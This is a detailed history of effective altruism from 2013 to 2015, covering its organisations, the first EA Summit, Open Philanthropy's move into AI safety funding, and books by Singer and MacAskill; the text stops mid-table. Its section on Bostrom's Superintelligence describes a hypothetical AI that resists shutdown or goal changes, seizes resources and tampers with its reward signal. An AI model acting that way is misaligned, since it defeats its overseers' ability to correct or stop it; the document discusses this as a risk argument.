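# Effective altruism from 2013 to 2015: from the EA Summit to the first EA Global

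## What was effective altruism in 2013, and how did its groups come together?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and acting on them. The name also refers to the movement that grew around it. In 2013 that movement consisted of a handful of small charities, many of them in Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some donors, students and readers of a few blogs.

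Its best-known argument is much older. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which *Timeline of effective altruism* dates to 1971, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by ought to wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer drew from this the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. On this view, neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference. Someone in a rich country who can save a stranger's life with a donation is therefore in the same position as the passer-by. The argument implies that people should give far more than most people consider normal, but it does not settle where the money should go, which became a central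 question for effective altruists.

In effective altruism, a cause is a broad problem that donors or workers may choose to address, such as global poverty, factory farming or the risks of advanced AI. Cause prioritisation means comparing causes with one another, rather than comparing, say, two malaria charities. The usual measure is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If one grant will certainly save 50 lives and another has a 1% chance of saving 10,000, the second has an expected value of 100 lives. Someone who goes by expected value alone will prefer the second grant, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

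Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens when someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. A doctor who takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled has less impact than the number of patients treated suggests. The same reasoning supports earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would probably have donated little of the salary. The philosopher Peter Unger had suggested something similar in 1996, writing that academics who could earn far more in business might even be morally required to do so and donate the difference.

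### The groups and the name

Two former investment analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find outstanding charities and publish the reasoning behind each choice. In mid-2013 it recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets; GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households; and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. It had also begun to look beyond such charities under the name GiveWell Labs, with backing from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

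The Oxford groups began in the spring of 2009, when Toby Ord, a philosopher who had decided to give away most of his lifetime income, met the graduate student William MacAskill in a college burial ground. Ord and MacAskill (2016) described the meeting in a conference talk. They had planned to talk for an hour but talked for five. Ord discussed intestinal worms, animal welfare and existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill thought Ord was "literally insane" about existential risk but agreed with him on the rest. That November they launched Giving What We Can, whose 23 founding members pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers and in its early years promoted earning to give. Its name refers to the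 approximate number of hours in a working life.

By August 2011 the two Oxford groups wanted to pay staff, and for that they needed a legal body over both. They also needed a word for the kind of person they were recruiting, because the term in use was a joke, "super-hardcore do-gooder". The directors and their colleagues collected suggestions and voted on 5 December 2011. "Rational" and "strategic" altruism had supporters, the latter at Leverage Research, but "Centre for Effective Altruism" won clearly. The founders meant the Centre (CEA) to be a legal shell without a public presence, and did not plan to name a movement. In 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman was still asking for suggestions in *A Name for a Movement* and leaning towards "Smart Giving". In February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". Singer then used the phrase in a TED talk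 published online in May 2013.

Several other groups had ties to the movement. The Life You Can Save, named after a book by Singer, asked people to pledge a smaller share of their income than Giving What We Can did. Effective Animal Activism, soon to become Animal Charity Evaluators, evaluated animal charities much as GiveWell evaluated poverty charities, and recommended The Humane League and Vegan Outreach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked on how to ensure that AI far more capable than people would be safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on clearer thinking. Leverage Research, led by Geoff Anders, studied psychology and looked for techniques to make altruists more productive. It had also set up The High Impact Network (THINK), a network of student groups.

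These last three had come less from philanthropy than from the "rationalist" community around LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and AI. The two communities already overlapped. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that sponsored LessWrong, and by his and MacAskill's account he told the blog's readers about GiveWell.

### Four focus areas

In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, sorted the movement's work into four areas. In order of apparent size, they were poverty reduction; "meta" work, such as career advice, rationality training and recruiting more altruists; the far future; and animal suffering. He left out environmentalism because he knew of few people who had examined all four areas and then chosen it.

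So concern about AI was part of effective altruism from the start, within the third area. The case for that area is that if future people matter about as much as those alive now, and astronomically many of them could exist, then nearly all the value at stake depends on whether humanity survives and flourishes. Even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction would then have enormous expected value. Nick Bostrom, the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, had published a version of the argument in 2003, and Nick Beckstead defended a related one in a doctoral thesis submitted in May 2013.

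Many in the movement resisted the practical conclusion. Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano argued that even someone who accepts the premise about the future may do more for it by pursuing nearer goals, such as reducing poverty, than by trying to prevent extinction directly. Peter Hurford, another active member, published three sceptical posts on LessWrong that summer, arguing that nobody had shown that such efforts worked. As the head of an AI institute, Muehlhauser had an interest in presenting the far future as one of four recognised branches, though he ranked it below poverty and meta work.

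### The Summit of 2013

The Effective Altruism Summit, held in the Bay Area from 30 June to 6 July 2013, was the first event to bring all these strands together. Muehlhauser wrote his list a few days afterwards. Leverage Research organised and hosted the summit. CFAR, whose staff taught there, described it as "masterminded by Leverage Research".

The fullest account is *Effective Altruism Summit*, a daily diary that Holly Morgan kept for The Life You Can Save's blog. She was not a neutral witness, because she had helped to build two of the Oxford groups. She shared a house with 75 other effective altruists, and there was a second house down the road for sleeping. On the Sunday, after icebreakers, eight groups introduced themselves: MIRI, CFAR, Leverage and its student network THINK, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can from Oxford, Effective Animal Activism, and The Life You Can Save.

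That evening Singer spoke by Skype about building a movement, and Morgan took three lessons from the talk. The first was that the drowning-child argument applies as long as one charity is proven effective, and she thought GiveWell had shown that the Against Malaria Foundation was. The second was that effective altruists should present their ideas in a way that allows for newcomers thinking differently, and the third was that they should avoid infighting.

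Peter Thiel, a billionaire entrepreneur who had funded some of the groups present, spoke on Monday evening. By Morgan's account, he argued that the world gains more from inventing new technologies than from spreading existing ones. She asked him why technological progress was good at all, when it had also produced factory farming, and he answered that moving resources towards technology would benefit everyone, including people in the developing world. The exchange suggests how much people in the house could disagree, since her question reflected the concerns of the animal-welfare advocates and his talk was closer to the interests of the technologists.

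Tuesday opened with introductory sessions, which Morgan slept through, on expected value and on replaceability, the question of who would do your job if you didn't. Later that day Rob Wiblin of CEA spoke on the value of choosing causes strategically and asked the audience why it might be a mistake for 20% of effective altruists to work on choosing causes. Karnofsky gave a talk about GiveWell and took questions.

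Rationality training filled much of the rest of the week. Anders had invited CFAR because he thought a single good technique could make a person at least 10% more effective, so one new technique each would noticeably increase the movement's impact. He gave no measurement to support this figure. Morgan writes that everyone attended 11 sessions over three days. In one, they treated their future selves as colleagues and put off a task only if the later self would do it better. In another, they rehearsed a trigger and a response for ten minutes until the pairing became habit. For "comfort zone expansion," CFAR took them to a shopping mall, where one participant taught a stranger chess, another sold phone-scratching as a service, and Morgan lost $80 to salespeople. She found the training excellent. Many of the people she met had come to effective altruism through LessWrong, so the community most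 worried about AI had a strong presence at the movement's first general meeting.

Morgan left excited about the speed of growth and optimistic about the groups working together, but resolved to do more to prevent conflicts between people.

### Retreat, conference and forum

In 2014 the organisers split the event in two. A retreat from 27 July to 1 August kept the first Summit's intimate format, and the Summit itself became a two-day conference in Berkeley on 2 and 3 August. *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014) gave the expected attendance as 175, which would make the Summit the movement's largest gathering so far. The ticket price was $600, with discounts for people who could not afford that. The organisers particularly wanted newcomers who did not yet work full-time on anything related to effective altruism. GiveWell, GiveDirectly and the Future of Humanity Institute were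 now on the list of groups sending people. Advertising the event on LessWrong, the organisers said that rationality and existential risk reduction were more than ever part of the movement.

Thiel spoke again. In a keynote, Wiblin discussed the worry that the label "effective altruism" might lose its meaning as the movement recruited more people. In a discussion on *Open Thread 2*, the shorthand for this problem was a person who gives $10 to Oxfam and calls that effective altruism. By then, CEA was setting up a project called Effective Altruism Outreach to build the movement and look after its public image.

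In 2018 an anonymous critic complained that Leverage had spent about $2 million between 2012 and 2016 and achieved little good. The critic also accused it of secrecy and of using its psychological methods on prospective staff and donors. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had run CEA before joining Leverage, replied the next year that Leverage was preparing a public account of its work.

The movement still lacked a public place to argue between conferences. Its Facebook group was busy but hard to search, and its main blog was by invitation only. On 10 September 2014 Ryan Carey launched the Effective Altruism Forum at the blog's old address. It had no ties to any institution at launch. Developers built it from LessWrong's code, with the same nested comments and "karma" votes. Three weeks later, Carey reported in *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum* that it had more than a hundred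 articles, on subjects from cosmopolitanism to human extinction.

In *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*, Carey predicted that few users would want to discuss the technical side of AI, and that those who did would go to LessWrong. The balance of topics was already a sensitive subject among commenters. One hoped the Forum would not devote 10% of its conversations to the risks of advanced AI and 1% to policy. Another asked, presumably in jest, whether balance required 99% for AI. A third warned that a community drawn mostly from LessWrong would waste its potential, and wanted Carey to recruit full-time charity workers.

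### How fast it grew

At the start of 2014, effective altruism seemed to be growing linearly rather than exponentially. Carl Shulman, in *Recent linear growth at Giving What We Can* (2014), counted 107 new members in 2011, 107 in 2012 and 120 in 2013. GiveWell's figures without Good Ventures looked similar up to 2012. But the number of small donors to GiveWell jumped after Singer's TED talk. GiveWell had 2,460 more of them in the first three quarters of 2013 than in the same period of 2012, compared with a rise of 813 the year before. Shulman thought there was too little data to rely on any model of growth.

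The next two years were steeper.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moved by GiveWell | $17.4m | $28.2m | $110.1m |
| The same, without Good Ventures | $8.2m | $13.4m | $39.7m |
| Donors to GiveWell's recommended charities | 8,320 | 9,044 | 14,287 |
| Giving What We Can members around the end of the year | 391 | over 850 | 1,599 |

"Money moved" means donations to recommended charities that GiveWell is confident its research influenced, in years that run from February to January. The total rose more than sixfold, but $70.4 million of the 2015 figure came from Good Ventures, which in effect reflected one couple's decision. Eight other donors of $1 million or more gave another $21.3 million. All other donors gave $18.4 million, a little over twice what such donors gave in 2013. The count probably misses some gifts, since GiveWell guessed that it had influenced another $7–10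 million in 2015 that it could not attribute with confidence. Only 28% of those who first gave in 2014 gave again in 2015. *GiveWell money moved forecasts and implications* puts the 2014 figure without Good Ventures at around 0.004% of American charitable giving.

Membership of Giving What We Can more than doubled in 2014, helped by a pledge drive that students in Cambridge ran that December. The organisation reported that the total pledged rose from $147 million to $344 million over the year. Those pledges were promises to give from decades of future income, and actual donations were much smaller. Giving What We Can's *Highlights from 2015* lists $443 million in total pledges and $3.4 million that members reported giving in the year to June 2015.

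It was harder to tell how many people kept the pledge. *The Importance of GWWC Cohort Data* criticised Giving What We Can for publishing head counts and pledge totals without showing what each year's recruits went on to give. The organisation's own review of 2014 estimated that between 45% and 80% of earlier recruits had met their pledge. *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas* later argued in its defence that generous members made up for the lapsed ones, bringing recorded donations to 117% of the amount pledged. But that figure covers only members who recorded their giving, and they were presumably more likely to have kept the pledge. Giving What We Can (2016) acknowledged that 45% of members had never signed in to the system for recording donations.

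Neither series can show whether interest in AI was growing. GiveWell's recommended charities all worked on global health and poverty. The Giving What We Can pledge covered only global poverty until late 2014, when the organisation opened it to any cause after long discussion (Kaufman, *GWWC Pledge History*, 2023). Before then, a donation to MIRI would not have counted towards either series.

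## Why did GiveWell Labs become the Open Philanthropy Project, and how did it come to fund AI safety?

GiveWell's usual method excluded AI because it considered only charities with strong evidence behind them, in fields GiveWell had chosen beforehand. GiveWell also had to recommend charities before knowing how much readers would give, so it needed ones that could use almost any sum well. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) wrote that this had "drastically narrowed" the options.

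GiveWell Labs had neither restriction. Its staff could consider any opportunity in any field, including a single project with no track record. Donors had promised at least $1 million in advance, and GiveWell planned to spend a quarter of its research time on Labs.

Good Ventures was expected to give much larger sums. Tuna and Moskovitz meant to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes and had not settled on a cause. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, spent a year talking to other philanthropists and advisers, and decided that GiveWell was the closest match. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They shared a list of priorities and divided the investigations, but each controlled only its own money. GiveWell also planned to move to the Bay Area, partly to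 make the collaboration easier.

In August 2014 GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) gave two reasons in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. They wanted a name that did not belong to only one of them. The work had also become "something extremely different" from finding evidence-backed charities for the global poor, and a new name was a step towards possibly running it separately. "Open" meant open to many causes and open about the work, including its shortcomings, as Good Ventures put it in *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project*. At first it was only a brand, and its staff all worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. It is now called Coefficient Giving.

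### Choosing causes

To choose among all possible fields, the staff began with "shallow investigations", brief studies of a problem, who was already working on it and what a donor might do. They then studied the more promising causes in more depth. Staff compared causes on their importance (how much harm is at stake), their crowdedness (how much money and attention they already receive) and their tractability (how likely further work is to help). A huge problem can rank below a smaller one if other donors already fund it well, or if nobody knows what to do about it.

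In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* applied these criteria to global catastrophic risks, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Berger thought that these risks, as a group, did well on importance and crowdedness. Many of the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe are not yet born and cannot hold governments to account, so governments and insurers tend to neglect the problem. The risks did less well on tractability, because a donor could hardly tell whether a grant had made an unprecedented event less likely. Berger tentatively concluded that the strengths outweighed this weakness.

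He was less worried about natural risks because humans have a long record of surviving them, and no comparable record with new technologies. If humans had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of surviving 30 such periods, or 300,000 years, would have been 0.9³⁰, about 4%, so the true natural risk is probably lower. Berger acknowledged that this argument is suspect, since only a species that has survived can make the calculation, but the figures for particular hazards also suggested that the natural risk is low.

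| Risk | Possible harm | Existing effort | Berger's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Flu pandemics now, engineered pathogens later | About $5bn from the US government in 2012, little from foundations | First choice |
| Geoengineering research and governance | Cooling the planet artificially could relieve extreme climate change, or cause conflict | About $10m a year worldwide | Second choice |
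| Advanced AI | Accidents, crime, extremely powerful autonomous agents | Investigation unfinished | Third, probably with less money |
| Nuclear weapons | Comparable to the first three | Tens of millions of dollars a year from philanthropy | More crowded |
| Asteroids | About a 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe this century | NASA had tracked 93% of those large enough | Low remaining risk |
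| Large volcanic eruptions | Under a 1% chance of major crop failures this century | No estimate given | Hard to predict, impossible to prevent |

Staff disagreed about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and Berger would normally have deferred to them. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment explaining their lack of concern, and thought one might be worth funding even if it proved them right. Karnofsky added in a note that he was considerably more favourable. He wanted to know whether the field's inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or neglect, and guessed it was neglect.

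### Karnofsky's earlier doubts

Two years before, Karnofsky had published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He already took the risks of AI seriously. GiveWell (2010) had written of "enormous risks and upsides" in AI, but judged the Institute a poor use of donors' money.

The Institute wanted to work out how to give a machine far more intelligent than people a "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had succeeded by its own standards and that 100 brilliant, experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the machine on. He reasoned that the proof, the definition of safety or the machine's picture of the world might be wrong, and that no experiment would have exposed the mistake beforehand.

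He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, but lets the driver ignore it. An "agent" would calculate the best action in much the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky saw no reason why advanced AI could not be a tool, and such a tool might help people design a safe agent later. In any case, he expected AI to develop so differently from the Institute's scenario that its theory would probably be irrelevant.

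He had equally serious doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and few achievements to support its belief in its own superior rationality, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. Muehlhauser, then its director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

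Some supporters argued that, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh everything else. He rejected the reasoning and noted that the Institute's most prominent figures did too.

He distinguished the organisation from the cause, though. He thought reducing the risk of global catastrophe looked promising, and suggested that donors set money aside until better organisations appeared. So funding AI safety later did not require him to take back everything he had written in 2012.

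AI was still not prominent in his thinking a year later. *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (Karnofsky 2013) listed seven worries, and AI appeared only in the first, as one of three technologies that could make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous. Karnofsky thought human extinction within a century very unlikely. In July 2014, *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (Karnofsky 2014) gave only limited weight to Bostrom's argument from the vast number of people who might live in the future, because it depended on speculation about a distant age. Karnofsky still favoured nearer goals, because tangible improvements had generally done more for later generations than projects based on uncertain theories about the far future.

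### The argument of *Superintelligence*

That same month Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that such a machine could be the last thing humanity built. His argument has several steps, each of which can be disputed separately.

The first is about how fast a machine's intelligence could grow. Bostrom treats the rate of growth as the effort going into improving the machine, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Until the machine reaches roughly human level, people supply most of the effort. After that it can do much of the work itself, so growth could accelerate sharply unless further improvements become harder just as fast. The first system through this "takeoff" might be too powerful for anyone to stop.

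An intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, because skill at achieving goals does not determine which goals to pursue. But very different goals call for some of the same means. A machine is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal, and extra materials and computing power are nearly always useful. It therefore has reason to resist interference and gather resources, whatever its final goal.

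In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the sole final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. It turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. (A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, but Bostrom had in mind a far more powerful machine with no other goal.) In another example, a factory AI that must make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

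Bostrom argues that the obvious remedy, giving the machine better goals, is difficult because nobody knows how to translate everything people value into instructions a computer can follow. A goal that leaves something out may be disastrous when a very capable agent pursues it. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the fear that the machine might understand perfectly well what people wanted and still pursue the flawed goal its programmers gave it.

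The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made headlines in August by agreeing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The *Economist*'s reviewer thought much of the book rested on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but still found it valuable.

A less friendly response came that autumn on the website Edge.org, where the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* compared belief in AI to religion. Lanier said the builders of the pyramids were told they were serving a god when they were really serving an elite, and he suspected something similar of people who talk about "helping the AI". The psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others wrote replies. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) answered that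 some participants had misunderstood the standard argument and had probably not had time to read the book.

MIRI had an obvious interest in the matter, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, similarly complained that many critics were attacking the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions rather than the better argument, about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified objective. Open Philanthropy agreed, and found the Edge.org replies both representative of the opposition and "largely unconvincing". That was a reasonable judgement of the replies, but perhaps a weak test of the sceptical position, because researchers who thought the subject not worth their time had little reason to write a careful rebuttal.

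### Puerto Rico and Musk's $10 million

Open Philanthropy had begun asking mainstream computer scientists what they thought of arguments like Bostrom's. It paused this effort when it heard that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was about to bring many of them together.

The meeting took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding and support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on familiar subjects such as jobs, law, and how and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the session on the most contentious subject, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The organising committee included Russell and the founders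 of DeepMind, a leading AI company that Google owned. Ord, Christiano, Muehlhauser and Geoff Anders of Leverage also attended. The organisers kept the press out so that people could speak freely.

An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers. On 15 January FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for such research. According to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said he was giving the money because leading researchers had called AI safety important and he agreed with them.

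Howie Lempel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised it, attended for the project and brought back what it called "a major update". In 2012 Karnofsky had complained about the lack of impressive endorsements, and now there were dozens. But the letter was broad, and signing it did not necessarily mean worrying about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this but argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, their opinion carried weight; if they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the danger were neglecting it. A careful rejection of the risk by the same experts would have counted against this argument, but Open Philanthropy had looked for one and not found it.

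In March 2015 biosecurity was still the top priority, and AI was in the second rank with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Open Philanthropy now considered AI "highly important and worthy of investment", but could not tell how crowded the field would be after Musk's gift. He had promised more than four times the combined total of MIRI's 2014 fundraising ($1,237,557) and the Future of Humanity Institute's 2013 budget (about £700,000, or roughly $1 million).

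### The grant round

FLI invited proposals for $6 million of Musk's money and received about 300. Applicants asked for about $100 million in total. Lempel reviewed the first round with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher at Baidu and one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and around May told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After attending the panel's final meeting in June, Open Philanthropy decided to contribute $1,186,000. The combined $7.2 million covered about 7% of what applicants had asked for and funded 37 projects, around one applicant in eight.

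Musk's donation had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, so if the panel chose any projects that lasted only one or two years, some of the later money would go unused. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the extra money also let the panel fund shorter projects, and staff persuaded a number of applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

The projects varied widely in subject and size. Russell, Christiano and Owain Evans each led work on how machines could learn what people value, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control received $136,000. The largest of the reported awards, about $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. Oxford University's *Elon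 Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the amount as £1 million, more than the Future of Humanity Institute spent in all of 2013. Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reports a much smaller award of $49,310, enough to fund one part-time researcher for a year.

GiveWell published its reservations along with the decision. It found fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led it to expect. Some good applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the grants were small relative to the work of applying. Deep learning was also "somewhat under-represented". That gap looks more serious now, since deep learning underlies today's leading models.

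GiveWell also disclosed close ties among the people involved. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who had joined GiveWell and took part in the decision. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director, Muehlhauser, now worked for GiveWell, and his successor shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. These ties make GiveWell's praise for the panel's choices less independent, though they do not show that the panel chose badly.

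In a review about a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before its grant. Six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The grant may have added fewer than eight projects, since FLI might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other awards. Eight grants, not necessarily the same ones, had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who would quite possibly have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also grown more worried that academics might describe their existing research as AI safety to get the money. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the $1.2 million but was less sure it had been worth his time.

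### The case for acting under uncertainty

In August 2015, after the grant, Open Philanthropy published its fullest explanation of why its priorities had changed. It argued that the welfare of other animals often depends on human decisions, even when people bear them no ill will. A fairly small gain in intelligence over our ancestors may have given humans that power, so machines only somewhat more intelligent than people might gain a similar advantage over us. Such machines might also change too quickly for people to learn from mistakes, and machine learning had so far made much more progress in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring appropriate goals.

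Open Philanthropy gave misuse more attention than Bostrom's argument did. Governments could use AI for surveillance, and a country that expected a rival to automate its military strategy might be tempted to act first, upsetting nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied dangers. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on it.

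The stated doubts were substantial, and some came from Karnofsky's 2012 criticism. Advanced tools might arrive before advanced agents and change the whole problem. Progress past human level might be slow, as it had been in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching strong players to beating everyone. A machine might tamper with its own reward signal instead of trying to affect the outside world. And if the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away, researchers closer to the time might do the important work and make early efforts redundant.

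Against this, Open Philanthropy cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. By late 2026 those ten years had passed and AI still could not do most jobs, but it was proving famous conjectures and often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

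Open Philanthropy concluded that the combination of plausible danger, very high stakes and extreme uncertainty favoured preparing. This is close to the reasoning Karnofsky had rejected as Pascal's mugging, but with a larger probability. Berger had guessed in 2014 that each of his three leading risks might have at least a 1% chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, and people insure against smaller chances than that. The August report gave no firmer figure.

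In September GiveWell announced that it had raised the priority of AI. Investigating the field was now a top priority in its work on catastrophic risks, alongside the search for a biosecurity specialist. Staff admitted that they could have spent less time on the FLI grant and more on that search. Spending on AI was still small. In 2015 Good Ventures gave GiveWell's recommended charities about 60 times as much as Open Philanthropy had added to the FLI grant round. The larger commitment was in staff time. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that Dewey would work on AI full-time, and that he and Beckstead would also spend significant time on it, leaving less for investigating other causes.

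## What did the books by Singer and MacAskill argue, and what did critics answer?

The philosophers Singer and MacAskill each introduced effective altruism to general readers in 2015, Singer with *The Most Good You Can Do* in April and MacAskill with *Doing Good Better* in July. Both books use global poverty as their main example and say far more about choosing charities and careers than about the far future. Neither is mainly about AI, which Open Philanthropy was moving up its list of priorities that year.

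### Singer on where to give

In his drowning child essay, Singer had argued that people should keep giving until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. He admits in the book that he has never done this. He and his wife gave about 10% of their income when he wrote the essay and about a third by the time of the book.

The new book is more concerned with where the money goes. It argues that if people ought to give because suffering and early death are bad, they have the same reason to prefer the gift that prevents more of both. Singer's first chapter, *What Is Effective Altruism?*, applies this to Miles Scott, a five-year-old with leukaemia. In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation let him be "Batkid" for a day in San Francisco, with a Batmobile and a crowd of 20,000. The charity's average wish costs $7,500, and Singer reckoned that the same money spent on bed nets would save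 at least three children. He added that Miles's own parents would surely have chosen a cure over the day out.

Singer's best-known comparison is between guide dogs and trachoma, an eye disease. The Earthbound Report's *The Most Good You Can Do, by Peter Singer* (2015) quotes figures of $40,000 for providing one guide dog in the United States and says preventing one case of blindness from trachoma can cost $20 to $100. At those prices, the money for one dog would prevent between 400 and 2,000 cases. In his TED talk, Singer had spoken of "curing" blindness. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In a 2013 TED talk Peter Singer claims*, challenged the figures, and he replied that he should have said "preventing" and that he owed the comparison to Ord. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact price, since even at $4,000 a case, one dog would cost as much as preventing ten cases.

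Singer also tries to compare benefits of different kinds. In one example, a donor can either spare one person 15 years of blindness or help pay for a new museum wing, improving 100 people's visits. Fifteen years is 5,475 days, or about 55 days for each of the 100 visitors, so the museum is the better choice only for someone who would accept that much blindness in exchange for seeing the wing. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon objects to adding up different people's benefits in this way. He holds that no number of football fans enjoying a broadcast could justify leaving a technician in severe pain for an hour. Scanlon's view gives the same answer as Singer's in the museum case, but the two views would differ wherever many small benefits added up to more than one large one.

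Much of the book profiles individual donors. Matt Wage, a student of Singer's, worked out that by giving a tenth of an average income he could save about 100 lives over his career. He turned down postgraduate study at Oxford for a job on Wall Street and was soon giving away about half his earnings. Ian Ross, who earned more than $400,000 in 2014, gave away over 95% of his after-tax income. Zell Kravinsky gave away most of a $45 million fortune and then a kidney, reasoning that a 1 in 4,000 risk of death didn't justify keeping it. Julia Wise and her husband give away half their income. She thinks the movement needs cheerful people rather than drained ones.

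These people show that such a life is possible, but Singer chose them, so they can't show how many others would enjoy it. He also cites a less encouraging experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood. When they added scientific evidence of a charity's effectiveness to its fundraising letters, people who had previously given $100 or more gave more often, but smaller donors gave less.

### MacAskill's five questions

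MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) opens with a charity that failed. In 1989 Trevor Field, a South African who worked in advertising, discovered the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that pumps water while children play on it. He left his job to promote it, and the idea attracted millions of dollars and the support of Jay-Z, Laura Bush and Bill Clinton. But the wheel was hard to turn, so children tired of it and village women often ended up pushing it themselves. It also cost several times as much as an ordinary hand pump, which usually worked better.

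MacAskill's remedy is to ask five questions before giving. The Center for Global Development, a think tank whose work he had praised, lists them in its notice of the book. The examples below come from *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's long review of the book, published in the *London Review of Books* that September.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| How many people benefit, and by how much? | Curing a blind 20-year-old does more good than giving a 40-year-old AIDS patient antiretroviral drugs |
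| Is this the most effective thing you can do? | Deworming improves Kenyan children's education more than extra textbooks or teachers do |
| Is this area neglected? | An additional doctor does about 100 times as much good in a very poor country as in Britain |
| What would have happened otherwise? | If you don't become a doctor, somebody else will probably take the post |
| What are the chances of success, and how good would success be? | An ambitious Oxford politics student has had about a 1 in 30 chance of entering Parliament, which MacAskill values at £8 million |

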